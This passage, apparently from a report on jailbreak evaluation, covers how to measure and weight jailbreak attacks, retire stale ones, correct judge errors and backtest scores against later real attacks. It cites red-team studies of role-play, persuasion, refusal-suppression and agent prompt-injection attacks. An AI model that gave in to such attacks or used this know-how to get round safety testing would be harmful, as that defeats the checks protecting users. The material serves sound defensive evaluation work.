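The estimate also assumes that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools, and it leaves out the cost of labour. A skilled attacker would need far fewer attempts, as the results for expert-chosen variants showed. Adding useless variants to the pool would raise the estimated cost without making any model safer.

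Cost is a suitable measure of what a determined attacker can achieve, because it allows for repeated attempts and doesn't require knowing each family's share. But it can miss serious weaknesses that fall short of the 75% threshold. If every structured-format attack succeeded on 60% of requests to model X, none would count as universal, and X would get the same lower bound as Y.

### What an attack teaches defenders

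Developers also train models on jailbreaks, and an attack that rarely works may still be useful for that. *How Jailbreak Attacks Inform Safety Alignment* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measures an attack's value by how much safer a model becomes when its developer builds a defence from the attack.

An attack's contribution depends on which others the developer already has. The researchers therefore use the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit among members of a team. It averages the improvement an attack brings over every possible order of adding the attacks:

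value of attack a = average of [safety with a and the attacks before it − safety with only the attacks before it]

Suppose a model's safety score is 0.2 without a defence and 0.6 after its developer uses attack A, attack B or both. Whichever attack comes first adds 0.4, and the other adds nothing. Each therefore has a Shapley value of 0.2, although either one alone would raise the score by the full 0.4.

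In one experiment, Zhou and colleagues compared ten categories of attack on Llama-3-8B, a small open-weight model. They built a separate defence from each category by adding examples to the model's prompt. This test measured each category on its own, so it didn't use Shapley values.

| Attack category | Success rate without a defence | Rank by success | Safety score of the resulting defence | Rank by safety score |
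|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-optimised text | 62% | 1 | 0.846 | 7 |
| Telling the model not to refuse | 27% | 2 | 0.904 | 1 |
| Role-play | 0% | 9 | 0.890 | 2 |

Role-play attacks never succeeded, but they produced the second-best defence. Across all ten categories, the rank correlation between success and defensive value was only 0.215. With so few categories, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.7. The ranks also exaggerate the differences, since the safety scores for first and seventh place were only 0.058 apart.

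The researchers also looked for the best combinations of attacks against Ministral-3-8B, another small model. Their score gave 80% of the weight to resisting jailbreaks and 20% to answering harmless requests.

| How the developer chooses attacks | Score with two attacks | Score with four attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Highest success rates | 0.572 | 0.861 |
| Best results when used alone | 0.538 | 0.545 |
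| Random choice, average of five sets | 0.618 | 0.534 |
| Searching for the best combination | 0.854 | 0.940 |

The attacks that performed best individually made a poor set. Choosing attacks by success rate was worse than choosing at random when selecting two, but much better when selecting four, so success rates still contain some useful information. Both experiments used small models and defences built into the prompt, and the values could be very different for a large model with separate filters.

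Searching for combinations takes a lot of work because each one requires building and testing a new defence. Ten attack categories give 1,024 combinations. In a third experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on the attacks and found that they could use results from about 150 to 200 combinations to predict the rest fairly well.

Defensive value shouldn't replace prevalence or severity in R_t(m). If role-play received a high weight because it makes good training material, that weight would not reflect how often attackers succeed with it. An evaluator could instead use defensive value to decide which attacks to share with developers and which to keep secret for later tests.

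## Retiring attacks and keeping scores comparable

Dropping an attack that no longer works on any model saves testing time, but the weakness behind it may remain. Dropping it also changes the score, even if the models stay the same.

### Why an attack stops working

A developer may have trained a model to resist the attack's mechanism, so that the model refuses a harmful request in any role-play, however the attacker words it. Retiring the attack is justified only if it fails for this reason.

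A model or its filter may instead recognise the exact wording of a popular prompt. Developers can collect such prompts from forums and train on them, but an attacker who rewords the prompt may still get through.

Other attacks depend on the model misreading a disguised request. A more capable model works out what the request means and refuses it. Weaker models may still misread it, so the attack remains useful against them.

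An attack can also become more successful as models become more capable. Huang and colleagues found that small models sometimes resisted attacks better than large ones because they couldn't follow complex instructions and gave irrelevant or incoherent replies. An evaluator who tested only small models might retire an attack just before it became dangerous.

| Why the attack fails | Same mechanism, new wording | Other models | Harmless request in the same form |
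|---|---|---|---|
| The model resists the mechanism | Still fails | Fails if they have similar training | Usually gets a normal answer |
| The model recognises the wording | Often works | Works if they haven't seen the wording | May get a refusal |
| The model sees through the disguise | Usually fails | Works on weaker models | Usually gets a normal answer |
| The model can't follow the attack | Usually fails | Works on more capable models | Gets a confused answer |

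The last column describes a quick test. The evaluator presents a harmless request, such as one for a bread recipe, in the same way as the harmful one. If the model answers normally, it can follow the attack, so it is probably refusing the harmful version because of the harm. If it also refuses the recipe, it is reacting to the form of the prompt.

Three of the models in MLCommons's 2026 round gave fewer harmful replies under attack than without it. Maple and colleagues couldn't tell whether the models had misunderstood the prompts or recognised the attacks, or whether the judge had failed to decode the replies. MLCommons may later test separately for refusals triggered by an attack's form and refusals triggered by the harmful request itself, which might explain the result.

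### How fast success rates fall

Failure-First, an AI safety research project, estimates that a typical jailbreak's success rate against new models halves every 6 to 18 months. It bases this on a few examples, not on repeated tests of the same attacks. Even if the range is right, it is too wide for an evaluator to schedule retirements in advance, because an attack that starts at 80% could be anywhere from about 20% to 50% a year later.

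The project also proposes an "evaluation half-life", the time in which a judge loses half its accuracy, though according to the project nobody has measured it. The concern is still reasonable, because an evaluator notices when an attack's success rate falls to zero but may not notice when a judge becomes less accurate, since its scores still look plausible.

Success rates may also fall in steps rather than gradually, as Chu and colleagues saw when OpenAI updated GPT-3.5, so an evaluator should track an attack's success across model releases as well as over time.

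A stricter judge can also make an attack look less effective than it used to. Huang and colleagues measured much lower success rates for some attacks than the original papers had reported. These attacks rewrite the request or break it into parts, which can remove the harmful purpose from the final prompt. The model may then answer without giving any harmful help, and a lenient judge counts that answer as a success.

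To measure the decline properly, an evaluator would run the same code and seeds on models released before and after the attack's publication, and use one judge throughout. Open-weight models suit this test because old versions remain available. Testing an unpublished variant of the attack too would help show whether publication caused the decline. If the published version weakens much faster than the variant, developers have probably trained their models on its wording.

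### A retirement procedure

An evaluator could retire an attack in four steps:

1. **Confirm the failures.** People read a sample of the replies, and the evaluator runs the harmless-request test.
2. **Try fresh variants.** The evaluator keeps the mechanism but changes the wording.
3. **Test other models.** These include open-weight and older models that people still use.
4. **Move the attack to a reserve list.** The evaluator keeps its code and human-labelled replies, and tests it occasionally.

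Results from Fang and colleagues show why the third step matters. Half of their 30 attacks never worked on GPT-OSS-120B, yet 20 of the 30 succeeded at least half the time on six or more of the ten models, so at least five attacks are in both groups. An evaluator who tested only GPT-OSS-120B would have retired attacks that worked on most of the other models.

Models can stay popular long after their release. MLCommons ranked candidates for its 2026 round by downloads over the previous month, and Qwen2.5-7B, released in 2024, made the final list. Developers can't patch copies people have already downloaded. An evaluation that covers only the latest hosted models could skip the third step, but it should describe the attack as retired for those models only.

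The reserve list is needed because newer models can lose their predecessors' resistance to an attack. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models*, a persuasion attack that made a single attempt without feedback succeeded 0.42% of the time against Fable 5 and 7.63% of the time against the newer Fable 5.1. An evaluator who had deleted the attack after testing Fable 5 would have missed this increase.

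Evaluators should retest a reserve attack whenever a developer releases a major new model, and at least once a year. They should return it to the main list after a confirmed success or good evidence that people are using it effectively.

Retiring an attack from routine testing shouldn't remove its weight from the score. Suppose 20% of real attempts use a prompt that no longer works, and the other 80% succeed 10% of the time. The overall success rate is 8%. If the evaluator deletes the failed attack and rescales the other weights, the score rises to 10%, although neither the model nor its attackers have changed. The evaluator should keep the 20% weight as long as people keep trying the prompt, and apply it to the latest result from the reserve tests.

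Weighting attacks equally creates a similar problem. In *AILuminate Security*, the paper on version 0.5 of MLCommons's benchmark, Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025) point out that weak attacks dilute the effect of the few strong ones. If two of ten attacks succeed 40% of the time and the other eight never work, the average is 8%. Retiring five of the eight doubles the average to 16%.

### How many attempts are enough

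A few dozen failures are weak evidence that an attack is finished. If each attempt has the same chance p of succeeding, and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing at least one success in n attempts is:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^n

A 95% chance of seeing at least one success from an attack that works 1% of the time requires at least 299 attempts (ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.99), rounded up).

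| True success rate | Attempts needed for a 95% chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Running an attack once on each of MLCommons's 264 seeds gives a 93% chance of seeing at least one success if the attack works 1% of the time, slightly below the 95% chance that 299 attempts would give. For occasional tests of reserve attacks, 59 attempts may be enough. That many would have had about a 99% chance of revealing that the persuasion attack worked on Fable 5.1.

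These numbers apply to each model separately. If an evaluator spreads 299 attempts over ten models, each model gets about 30, and an attack that fails all 30 times could still have a success rate of almost 10%.

The attempts should also use many different wordings. Suppose one in 20 rewordings of an attack always works and the others never do, so the average success rate is 5%. An evaluator who writes ten rewordings and runs each 30 times has only a 40% chance of including one that works. With 299 rewordings, the evaluator would almost certainly include one.

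A judge that misses harmful replies increases the number of attempts needed. MLCommons's judge missed 16.4% of them when checked against human labels. At that rate, a true success rate of 1% would appear as 0.84%, and the evaluator would need 357 attempts instead of 299. False alarms are a bigger problem, because a judge that wrongly flags 5% of safe replies would flag about 15 of 299 failed attempts. People therefore have to read every flagged reply before the evaluator can conclude that the attack never worked.

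### The cost of a fixed threshold

A threshold chosen in advance makes retirement harder to manipulate, because the evaluator can't set it after seeing which developer would benefit. But any threshold above zero lets the evaluator retire an attack that still sometimes works, and Goel and colleagues note that an attacker needs to succeed only once. At a success rate of 1%, someone who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success. At 5%, the limit used for gonorrhoea drugs, the chance is over 99%.

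Chance also affects which attacks the evaluator retires. Suppose it retires an attack when the measured success rate is below 1%, which means at most two successes in 299 attempts. An attack with a true rate of 2% would meet this condition about 6% of the time, so an evaluator reviewing 20 such attacks would wrongly retire about one. Requiring the same result in two successive rounds would cut the risk for each attack to about 0.4%, but it would delay every justified retirement by a round.

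A lower threshold is safer but requires more testing. Ruling out a 0.1% success rate takes ten times as many attempts as ruling out 1%. An evaluator could reserve the lower threshold for the gravest harms, such as help with biological weapons, and keep any attack with even one confirmed success in those areas.

### Keeping attacks secret

Developers can't train directly on attacks they haven't seen, so held-out attacks should stay useful longer than public ones. MLCommons publishes its taxonomy, its scoring rules and the error rates of its judge, but withholds the names of the attacks, the finished prompts, the code, and the models and instructions that make up the judge. A developer with a copy of the judge could use it to block every reply that would count as harmful, and so get a perfect score.

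However, MLCommons took its seed requests from a public practice set, so a developer could train a model on them even without knowing the attacks. MLCommons plans to use a private set in future.

*Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025) presents BenchRisk, a system for rating how well benchmarks guard against misleading their users. The paper identifies 57 possible failures and rates 26 benchmarks on five qualities. One is longevity, which measures protection against problems that develop over time, such as developers training on the test. Twenty of the 26 benchmarks scored 11 or lower out of 100 for longevity, including six that scored zero. AILuminate, MLCommons's general safety benchmark, scored highest with 75, followed by the private version of ARC-AGI, a reasoning test, with 52.

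To produce these scores, the researchers multiplied each failure's estimated severity by its estimated likelihood. For example, they gave unlimited runs of a benchmark a severity of 0.8 and a starting likelihood of 1. Restricting access cuts the likelihood by 70%, which lowers the risk from 0.8 to 0.24 and adds 0.56 points to the benchmark's score before rescaling.

The longevity scores are expert judgements about protection, so they don't show how long a benchmark will last. Five reviewers who rated one benchmark separately agreed only moderately. The method also gives points for confidentiality, so private benchmarks will tend to score well. AILuminate shares at least one author with the study. McGregor and colleagues compared longevity scores with how quickly AI systems overtook people on seven benchmarks. Progress was slowest on the private ARC-AGI benchmark, but they consider seven benchmarks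 far too few to draw a conclusion.

Keeping a test secret does not fully protect it from overfitting. Competitors ran about 10,000 evaluations on private ARC-AGI over four years, and its creators suspect that this was enough to overfit the test. A team that keeps every change that raises its score gradually adapts its system to the test, even without seeing the questions. A jailbreak evaluator should therefore limit how often developers can test against held-out attacks.

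Testing a hosted model can also expose the prompts, because they pass through the developer's computers. Partly for this reason, MLCommons tested only open-weight models. This let it control who kept the data, but excluded many of the most widely used AI systems. Evaluators can check for some leaks with canaries, unique strings hidden in the test files. If a model later reproduces one, its training data probably included the files. Abdelnabi and colleagues recommend making canaries common practice.

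The strongest objection to secrecy is that outsiders can't check whether the evaluator has copied the attacks correctly or chosen them fairly. In response, MLCommons keeps the prompts, replies, human labels and code so that authorised auditors and researchers can inspect them under controlled conditions. So far, one of its member organisations has reviewed the attack code. A review by an auditor from outside MLCommons who was free to publish criticism would be more convincing.

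Hashes could make such audits stronger. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. *RealVuln* (Pellew and Raza, 2026) describes a benchmark for tools that look for security flaws in code, and each version of the benchmark is identified by hashes of its files. If an evaluator published hashes of its secret prompts before a round, an auditor could later confirm that the evaluator had used those prompts and hadn't changed any that were supposed to stay the same.

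Another option is to generate a new set of prompts regularly, as Zhang and colleagues propose in *Jailbreak Distillation*. Developers then have less time to train on each set, but the evaluator needs a way to compare scores from different sets.

### What changed between MLCommons's two rounds

The average gap between plain and attacked prompts was 19.8 percentage points in version 0.5 of MLCommons's benchmark, published in October 2025, and 7.57 points in version 1.0 a year later. Almost every part of the test changed between the two versions.

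| | Version 0.5 | Version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 39 | 8 |
| Seeds | 1,200 | 264 |
| Kinds of harm | 12 | 11 |
| Attacks in the results | At least 19 | 11 |
| Harmful replies the judge missed | 17.1% | 16.4% |
| Safe replies the judge flagged | 29.7% | 37.9% |
| Harmful replies to plain requests | 20.1% | 11.1% |
| Harmful replies under attack | 39.9% | 18.7% |

The choice of models could account for part of the drop. In version 1.0, the three smaller models had an average gap of about 21 points, so the five larger ones must have averaged slightly below zero. MLCommons had planned to test ten models but lost two when the hosting service changed what it offered. If both had been small models with the same average gap, the overall average gap would have been about 10 points instead of 7.57.

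The seeds also differed in difficulty. For version 1.0, MLCommons chose requests that most trial models had handled safely, which would tend to lower the rate of harmful replies to plain requests.

A change of judge can also narrow the gap. If the judge makes the same errors with and without an attack, then:

measured gap = true gap × (1 − share of harmful replies missed − share of safe replies flagged)

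Suppose the true gap is 20 points. If the judge missed 10% of harmful replies and flagged 10% of safe ones, the measured gap would be 16 points. If both error rates were 20%, it would be 12. An evaluator who changes judges can keep scores comparable by saving old replies and running the new judge on them.

Chouldechova and colleagues say that comparing two rates is meaningful only if the rates estimate comparable quantities and each is a valid measurement of its own quantity. MLCommons's two rounds don't meet the first condition because they used different attacks and harmful requests, and the judges' high error rates make the second doubtful. The drop between the rounds therefore can't show that models became safer.

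Small details of the procedure can change scores and rankings, so an evaluator who wants to compare rounds has to keep them fixed as well. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, researchers repeatedly sent a model harmful requests without changing the wording. The measured success rate was 100% when they checked only for refusal phrases, but 50% when a language model judged the answers. Changing the number and arrangement of attempts also reversed the ranking of two attacks.

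### Linking rounds like a price index

Statisticians who maintain a consumer price index face a similar problem. The index tracks the cost of a basket of goods, but people's purchases change, so the statisticians have to update the basket without counting the update as a change in prices. Abdelnabi and colleagues propose the same approach for tests of AI agents that do security work. Their basket would have a stable part for long-term comparison and a live part drawn from new software flaws and current competitions.

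For jailbreaks, the stable part would be anchor attacks that the evaluator keeps unchanged from round to round, and the live part would be the attacks chosen for the current period. Abdelnabi and colleagues don't give a formula for joining the scores, but price statisticians often join price series by measuring the old and new baskets of goods in the same period.

This invented example applies that method to one developer's model:

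| Round | Old list | New list | Linked index |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12% | 30% | 100 |
| Second | Not run | 24% | 80 |

The attack success rate on the new list fell from 30% to 24%, so the index is 24 ÷ 30 × 100, or 80. Someone who compared only the published figures, 12% from the old list and 24% from the new one, would think the model had become twice as easy to jailbreak.

The link assumes that success on the old list would have fallen in the same proportion, from 12% to 9.6%. This could be wrong if the developer trained against the new attacks and neglected the old ones. Anchor attacks can be used to check this. If they had succeeded 12% of the time in the first round and 15% in the second, the model would have become weaker against them, and a single index of 80 would not show this.

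Anchors can mislead too, because developers may learn their wording. The evaluator should keep some of them secret and compare them with public ones from the same family. If attack success falls from 20% to 5% on the public anchors but only from 20% to 15% on the secret ones, most of the apparent improvement probably comes from the model recognising familiar prompts.

The evaluator can also save a copy of an open-weight model and test it in every round with the same settings. If this unchanged model's score on the anchors moves by more than chance would explain, something in the test has changed, such as the judge.

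Errors build up as the evaluator adds links. If each score in the example came from 792 independent attempts, chance alone would give the index of 80 a 95% range of about 68 to 94. After four links of similar precision, the index could be almost 30% too low or 40% too high.

A linked index can also drift downward, because evaluators tend to add attacks while the attacks are strong, and developers then train against them. Suppose the success rate of every new list starts at 30% and falls to 24% by the next round, when another list replaces it. The index goes from 100 to 80, then 64, then 51. Yet someone using the latest attacks still succeeds 30% of the time in every round.

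The index therefore measures progress against attacks the evaluator has already listed, while the unlinked score on the newest list is a better guide to current risk. An evaluator should publish both. It should also rerun an early list in full every few rounds, and start a new series if this direct comparison differs sharply from the linked index.

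## Testing whether the evaluation predicts real attacks

An index's scores can stay comparable for years without predicting what attackers achieve. To find out whether the scores are predictive, an evaluator has to compare them with later real attacks, much as researchers measure how well a flu vaccine works once the season is under way.

### Freezing the list

The test has four steps:

1. On a fixed date, the evaluator freezes its attack list, weights and judge.
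2. It scores a group of models and records the exact version of each.
3. It collects attacks that nobody had recorded before that date, along with confirmed cases of misuse.
4. It runs the new attacks on the same model versions and compares the results, and the misuse records, with the frozen scores.

An evaluator with well-dated records can run this test as a backtest, like VaxSeer's, by choosing a past freeze date instead of waiting for new attacks. The later attacks should come from the period when people would have used the score, such as 3 to 14 months after the freeze.

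Three measures cover different uses of the score. The first, Kendall's tau, measures how well the score ranks models. It is the share of model pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The second is the average error in the predicted success rate. The third is coverage, which the evaluator recalculates using the attacks people actually used instead of the forecast.

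The baseline to beat is last period's list, run on the same models with the same judge. If the new list predicts no better, updating it achieved nothing. In this invented example, the new list does better:

| Model | Predicted by last period's list | Predicted by new list | Success rate of later attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9% | 24% | 30% |
| B | 4% | 12% | 22% |
| C | 10% | 15% | 18% |
| D | 6% | 8% | 9% |
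| E | 2% | 3% | 6% |

The new list puts nine of the ten pairs of models in the right order (tau = 0.8), with an average error of 4.6 percentage points. Last period's list puts seven pairs in the right order (tau = 0.4), with an average error of 10.8 points. The new list still underestimates the success rate for every model. A buyer could use it to choose between models, but a regulator who needs to know how often attacks succeed would get too low a figure.

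An adequate test needs more than five models. Even with eight models, the number in MLCommons's 2026 round, a list of attacks with no predictive value would put at least 22 of the 28 pairs of models in the right order by chance about 3% of the time.

The evaluator also has to keep later information out of the frozen list. *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids* (2026), a study of software that detects attacks on power grids, shows how much this matters. One detector scored 0.99 out of 1 when the researchers mixed earlier and later records at random, but 0.87 in a stricter test that separated them by time. This detector had the highest score in the random test and the largest drop. Scores also varied with the cut-off date. The study's main system averaged 0.88 across eight tests with different cut-off dates, but scored 0.80 on the single split that the researchers had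 originally used. An evaluator should therefore repeat the backtest with several freeze dates.

### The closest attempts so far

No published jailbreak evaluation appears to have run the full test. *Blind, Not Weak* (2026) ran one part of it. The researchers built a defence on 31 May 2026 for models that read images. They then tested it on four attacks that they added to the evaluation on 16 July. But those attacks came from existing literature, so they were new only to the evaluation.

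*SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) compared how 24 models ranked on a fixed set of safety tests with how they ranked on new prompts, which a language model wrote using records of real AI incidents. The rank correlation (tau) was −0.016, so the fixed tests predicted the models' order on the new prompts no better than chance. Five well-known models, including GPT-4o and Grok 4, scored at least 93% on the fixed tests but responded safely to fewer than 70% of the new harmful prompts.

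The fixed score was an average of nine tests. Seven checked whether a model refused harmful requests, and two checked whether its replies contained harmful language. When Deniz and colleagues used only the seven refusal tests, tau rose to 0.67, meaning about 84% of pairs were in the right order. Separate batches of new prompts agreed with one another at about 0.93, so randomness in writing the prompts explains little of the remaining gap.

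However, mixing different kinds of test doesn't always ruin a ranking. On HELM Safety, another set of fixed tests, tau was 0.60 for the full average and 0.51 for refusal tests alone, although this comparison covered only ten models. Also, software, not attackers, generated the new prompts. The study therefore measures how well rankings hold up on new requests, which is probably an easier test than a new attack family.

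### The 2025 agent-hijacking study

In January 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, gave an early warning about old attack lists. Its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* concerns prompt injections hidden in emails, files or websites that an AI agent reads while working for a user. The user is usually the victim of these attacks, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker.

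CAISI used AgentDojo, a public test with simulated tools for office work, travel, Slack and banking, to test an agent based on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The new model resisted known attacks much better than its predecessor. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed attacks specifically for this model, using some of the office tasks, and tried them on office tasks they had held back. The strongest old attack succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new one succeeded 81% of the time.

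Because the team held tasks back, the new attacks can't have succeeded just by fitting the tasks used to develop them. The attacks also worked in the other three settings. The old result underestimated what a skilled attacker could do by 70 percentage points. But the study covers one model from 2024, so it can't show whether old attacks still rank models correctly. Also, the 81% was achieved by experts who set out to beat this model, and typical attackers may do much worse.

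CAISI also tried attacks on five harmful tasks 25 times each, which raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. The average rose no further because some attacks kept failing. If every attempt had a 57% chance of success, almost every attack would have worked at least once in 25 attempts. Testing each attack only once can therefore greatly understate the risk for some tasks and be about right for others.

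CAISI followed this with a much larger study. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Ahmad, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2026) describes a public contest run by Gray Swan, an AI security company. The 464 participants made 272,000 attack attempts against 13 leading models and succeeded 8,648 times (3.2%), including at least once against every model.

According to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, attacks that beat the more robust models were especially likely to work on weaker ones, but the reverse wasn't true. An evaluator with room for a limited number of attacks should therefore favour those that have worked on robust models.

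*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, lists rounds of the contest in late 2025, early 2026, and April, June, July and August 2026. An evaluator could use these rounds for a backtest: take the attacks that worked in April, run them on the models entered in July, and compare the scores with what the July participants achieved. This would be a better test than any published so far, but it would cover only prompt injections by people competing for prizes, so a good result wouldn't prove that a list of jailbreaks predicts criminal misuse.

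### Fixed lists and adaptive attackers

More recent comparisons also found that adaptive attacks succeed more often than fixed ones. *CART* (2026) replayed standard test prompts on several models, then used software that revised the prompts in response to each model's replies. Every model failed more often in the adaptive test. Claude had looked fairly robust on the original prompts but showed a large gap between the two tests. But the study also counts factual errors and needless refusals as failures, and direct jailbreaks had one of the lowest failure rates, so the increase doesn't measure jailbreak success.

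In *MobileJailBench*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested agents that operate a simulated phone. Their software tries each harmful task once, then retries the failed tasks with a different approach. This raised the success rate against Qwen3.5-122B to 100%. Because successful tasks are never retried, the rate can only go up, so the 100% isn't comparable with a success rate from trying each attack once.

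Extra attempts alone can account for much of an adaptive attack's advantage. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 requests to Llama 2 7B Chat, an older model, without a jailbreak. They sampled 50 replies to each request at a setting that makes replies more random, and 83% of the requests got at least one reply judged harmful. In the earlier study by Chu and colleagues that supplied the requests, one attempt at each had succeeded 31% of the time, and the best jailbreak had reached 88% with about 50 attempts. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, a fair comparison should give fixed and adaptive attacks the same number of attempts.

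*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that human attackers consistently outperform automated methods in tests of leading models. The study included its own contest, with 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. Participants could watch the agent's reasoning and actions as it responded to their attacks. Real attackers often can't see these, so the contest may overstate what they could do.

A score from a fixed list of attacks is therefore likely to be too low for a skilled, persistent attacker. It could still be accurate for people who copy a known prompt and give up after a few tries, but none of these studies tested that.

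### Why agreement and zeros can mislead

FAR.AI's random and expert pools mostly agreed on where Grok and Gemini were weakest. Timm and colleagues used the same techniques, requests and judge for both pools, so this agreement doesn't show that one attack list can predict the results of another. A proper test would use a second pool built only from techniques that appeared after the first was complete.

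Finding no universal jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also does not rule them out. If 0.3% of all possible variants were universal, a random sample of 1,000 would still contain none about 5% of the time. Statisticians use the rule of three to estimate this limit. When a sample contains no cases, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is roughly 3 divided by the sample size.

Universal variants could still matter if their share were much lower. At 0.05%, a test of 1,000 variants would include none about 61% of the time, but an attacker who tried 5,000 would have a 92% chance of finding at least one.

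The limit applies only to the random pool, because the expert's 500 variants weren't a random sample. It also holds only if the test detects every universal jailbreak in the sample. If it detected only half, the limit would double to about 0.6%. The sample includes only variants built from FAR.AI's 67 techniques, so the limit doesn't cover attacks that use anything else. Timm and colleagues point out that adaptive attacks, which they left out, can be particularly effective against the most robust models.

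### Correcting for a judge's errors

Judge errors can distort both sides of a backtest. Epidemiologists face the same problem when they use an imperfect medical test to estimate how common a disease is. For jailbreaks, the false positive rate is the share of safe replies that the judge flags as harmful, and the false negative rate is the share of harmful replies that it misses. The observed success rate combines correct flags and false alarms:

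observed rate = true rate × (1 − false negative rate) + (1 − true rate) × false positive rate

Rearranging this gives the correction:

true rate = (observed rate − false positive rate) ÷ (1 − false positive rate − false negative rate)

FAR.AI's judge had a false positive rate of 2.3% and a false negative rate of 23.6%. Correcting for these errors changes an observed success rate of 5% to (5 − 2.3) ÷ (100 − 2.3 − 23.6), or about 3.6%. The corrected rate is lower because safe replies are far more common than harmful ones, so false positives outnumber false negatives even though the false negative rate is much higher. With these error rates, the correction lowers observed rates below about 9% and raises higher ones. For example, 50% becomes 64%.

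The correction's accuracy depends on the accuracy of the error rates. FAR.AI's false positive rate is based on 8 mistakes in 354 safe replies, so the true rate could plausibly be between 1.1% and 4.4%. An observed rate of 5% would be corrected to 5.2% if the false positive rate is 1.1%, and to 0.8% if it is 4.4%.

FAR.AI's sampling causes a bigger problem. For Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, Timm and colleagues balanced the sample between replies the judge had flagged and replies it hadn't. If the judge flags only 5% of replies in a full run, a balanced sample contains far too few unflagged replies, which include all the judge's misses. The published counts imply that 58 of the 206 unflagged replies from these two models were successful jailbreaks. If the same share held in a run with 5% of replies flagged, the true success rate would be about 32%, not 3.6%.

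That share depends heavily on the model, since none of the 198 unflagged replies from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 was a successful jailbreak. So although the 3.6% is calculated correctly, it isn't a reliable estimate for any particular model. The sample contained no successes against Claude or GPT, so it can't show how often the judge would miss one.

### Why the correction fails for MLCommons

For MLCommons, the formula gives a corrected rate of about −42%, which is impossible. The observed rate was 18.65%, and the judge's false positive and false negative rates were 37.9% and 16.4%, so the calculation is (18.65 − 37.9) ÷ (100 − 37.9 − 16.4).

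The judge's false positive rate in the full run can't have exceeded the share of replies it flagged, unless the judge was worse than chance. That share was 1.56% (3 of 192 replies) for plain requests about violent crime.

The most likely explanation is that the two sets contained different kinds of replies. Maple and colleagues measured the error rates on 859 replies to 15 seed prompts from 12 models, while the full run used 264 seeds and eight models. The judge first checks for a clear refusal, which it counts as safe. Replies that combine a warning with some information are harder to classify, and the smaller set may have contained more of them.

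To see how large the effect could be, suppose the judge wrongly flags 2% of plain refusals and 50% of other safe replies. Suppose also that plain refusals make up a quarter of the safe replies in the test set but 90% in the full run. The false positive rate is then 38% in the test set and 6.8% in the full run, and using the full run's rate gives a corrected success rate of about 15%.

The human labels may also be part of the problem. Nine people labelled the first 40 replies and mostly agreed on the final judgement, but only one person labelled each of the rest. If that person was too lenient, the judge was right about some of the replies it seemed to flag wrongly. Maple and colleagues found that the labels seemed to depend more on which model wrote the reply than on who labelled it.

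The team also used these replies to choose the judge. Choosing the judge that does best on a set of replies usually makes its error rates on that set look too low. Here they were too high, so the way the judge was chosen can't explain the mismatch.

MLCommons grades each model relative to a reference model, which removes errors that affect all models equally but not errors that differ between models. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks succeed 50% of the time against two models, and the judge is 80% accurate on both, yet the measured success rates are 46% for the first and 60% for the second. This would happen if the judge missed 24% of harmful replies and flagged 16% of safe ones for the first model, but missed 10% and flagged 30% for the second.

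An evaluator can avoid borrowed error rates by checking replies from the run itself. People would label a random sample of the flagged replies and another of the unflagged ones, and the evaluator would then calculate:

true rate = share flagged × share of those that are harmful + share unflagged × share of those that are harmful

Suppose the judge flags 18.65% of replies. If people find that 60% of the flagged replies and 3% of the unflagged ones are harmful, the true rate of harmful replies is about 13.6%. The evaluator should make this correction separately for each model, and for both the frozen list and the later attacks in a backtest.

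### Agreeing on what counts as success

If the two sides of a backtest define success differently, no correction can help. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compares six widely used judges and points out that their designers defined success differently. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, changing the evaluation procedure moved one attack family from the top of a ranking to the bottom.

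A judge with high overall accuracy can still get the success rate badly wrong. In the comparison by Huang and colleagues, a language-model judge from HarmBench was 79.7% accurate, but only 52.7% of the replies it flagged were real successes. Their figures imply that it counted 112 successes among 330 replies when there were 73, giving a success rate of 34% instead of 22%.

A judge can also give the same reply different verdicts. *The Great Pretender* (2026) proposes running the judge several times and counting an attack as successful only if every verdict is "harmful". This reduces false positives but increases false negatives. For example, if a judge has a 10% chance of being wrong each time, independently of its other verdicts, requiring three "harmful" verdicts cuts the false positive rate from 10% to 0.1% but raises the false negative rate from 10% to 27%. Repeating the judgment doesn't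 correct consistent errors, such as always misreading a particular cipher.

### What developers would have to share

A test against real misuse needs records that only developers have:

- the number of attempts and successes for each attack family, by month and model version
- the date when each family first appeared, including in older logs that the developer searched again later
- the dates of changes to the model and its filters
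- confirmed misuse cases, with the technique used and the harm that followed
- random samples of flagged and unflagged replies for people to check
- access to the model versions that the evaluator originally scored

The number of attempts is essential because popular models attract more misuse. A model with 200 confirmed successes in 100,000 attempts has resisted attacks better than one with 50 in 5,000, although the first has four times as many successes.

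Privacy is one obstacle. Monthly totals would protect most users, but people would still have to read some conversations to check the judge. Uneven detection is another, because a developer with good monitoring will find more successful attacks and may look worse than one that barely checks. Companies with poor results also have less reason to share them. An outside auditor could check how each company counts, but it couldn't count attacks that a company never recorded.

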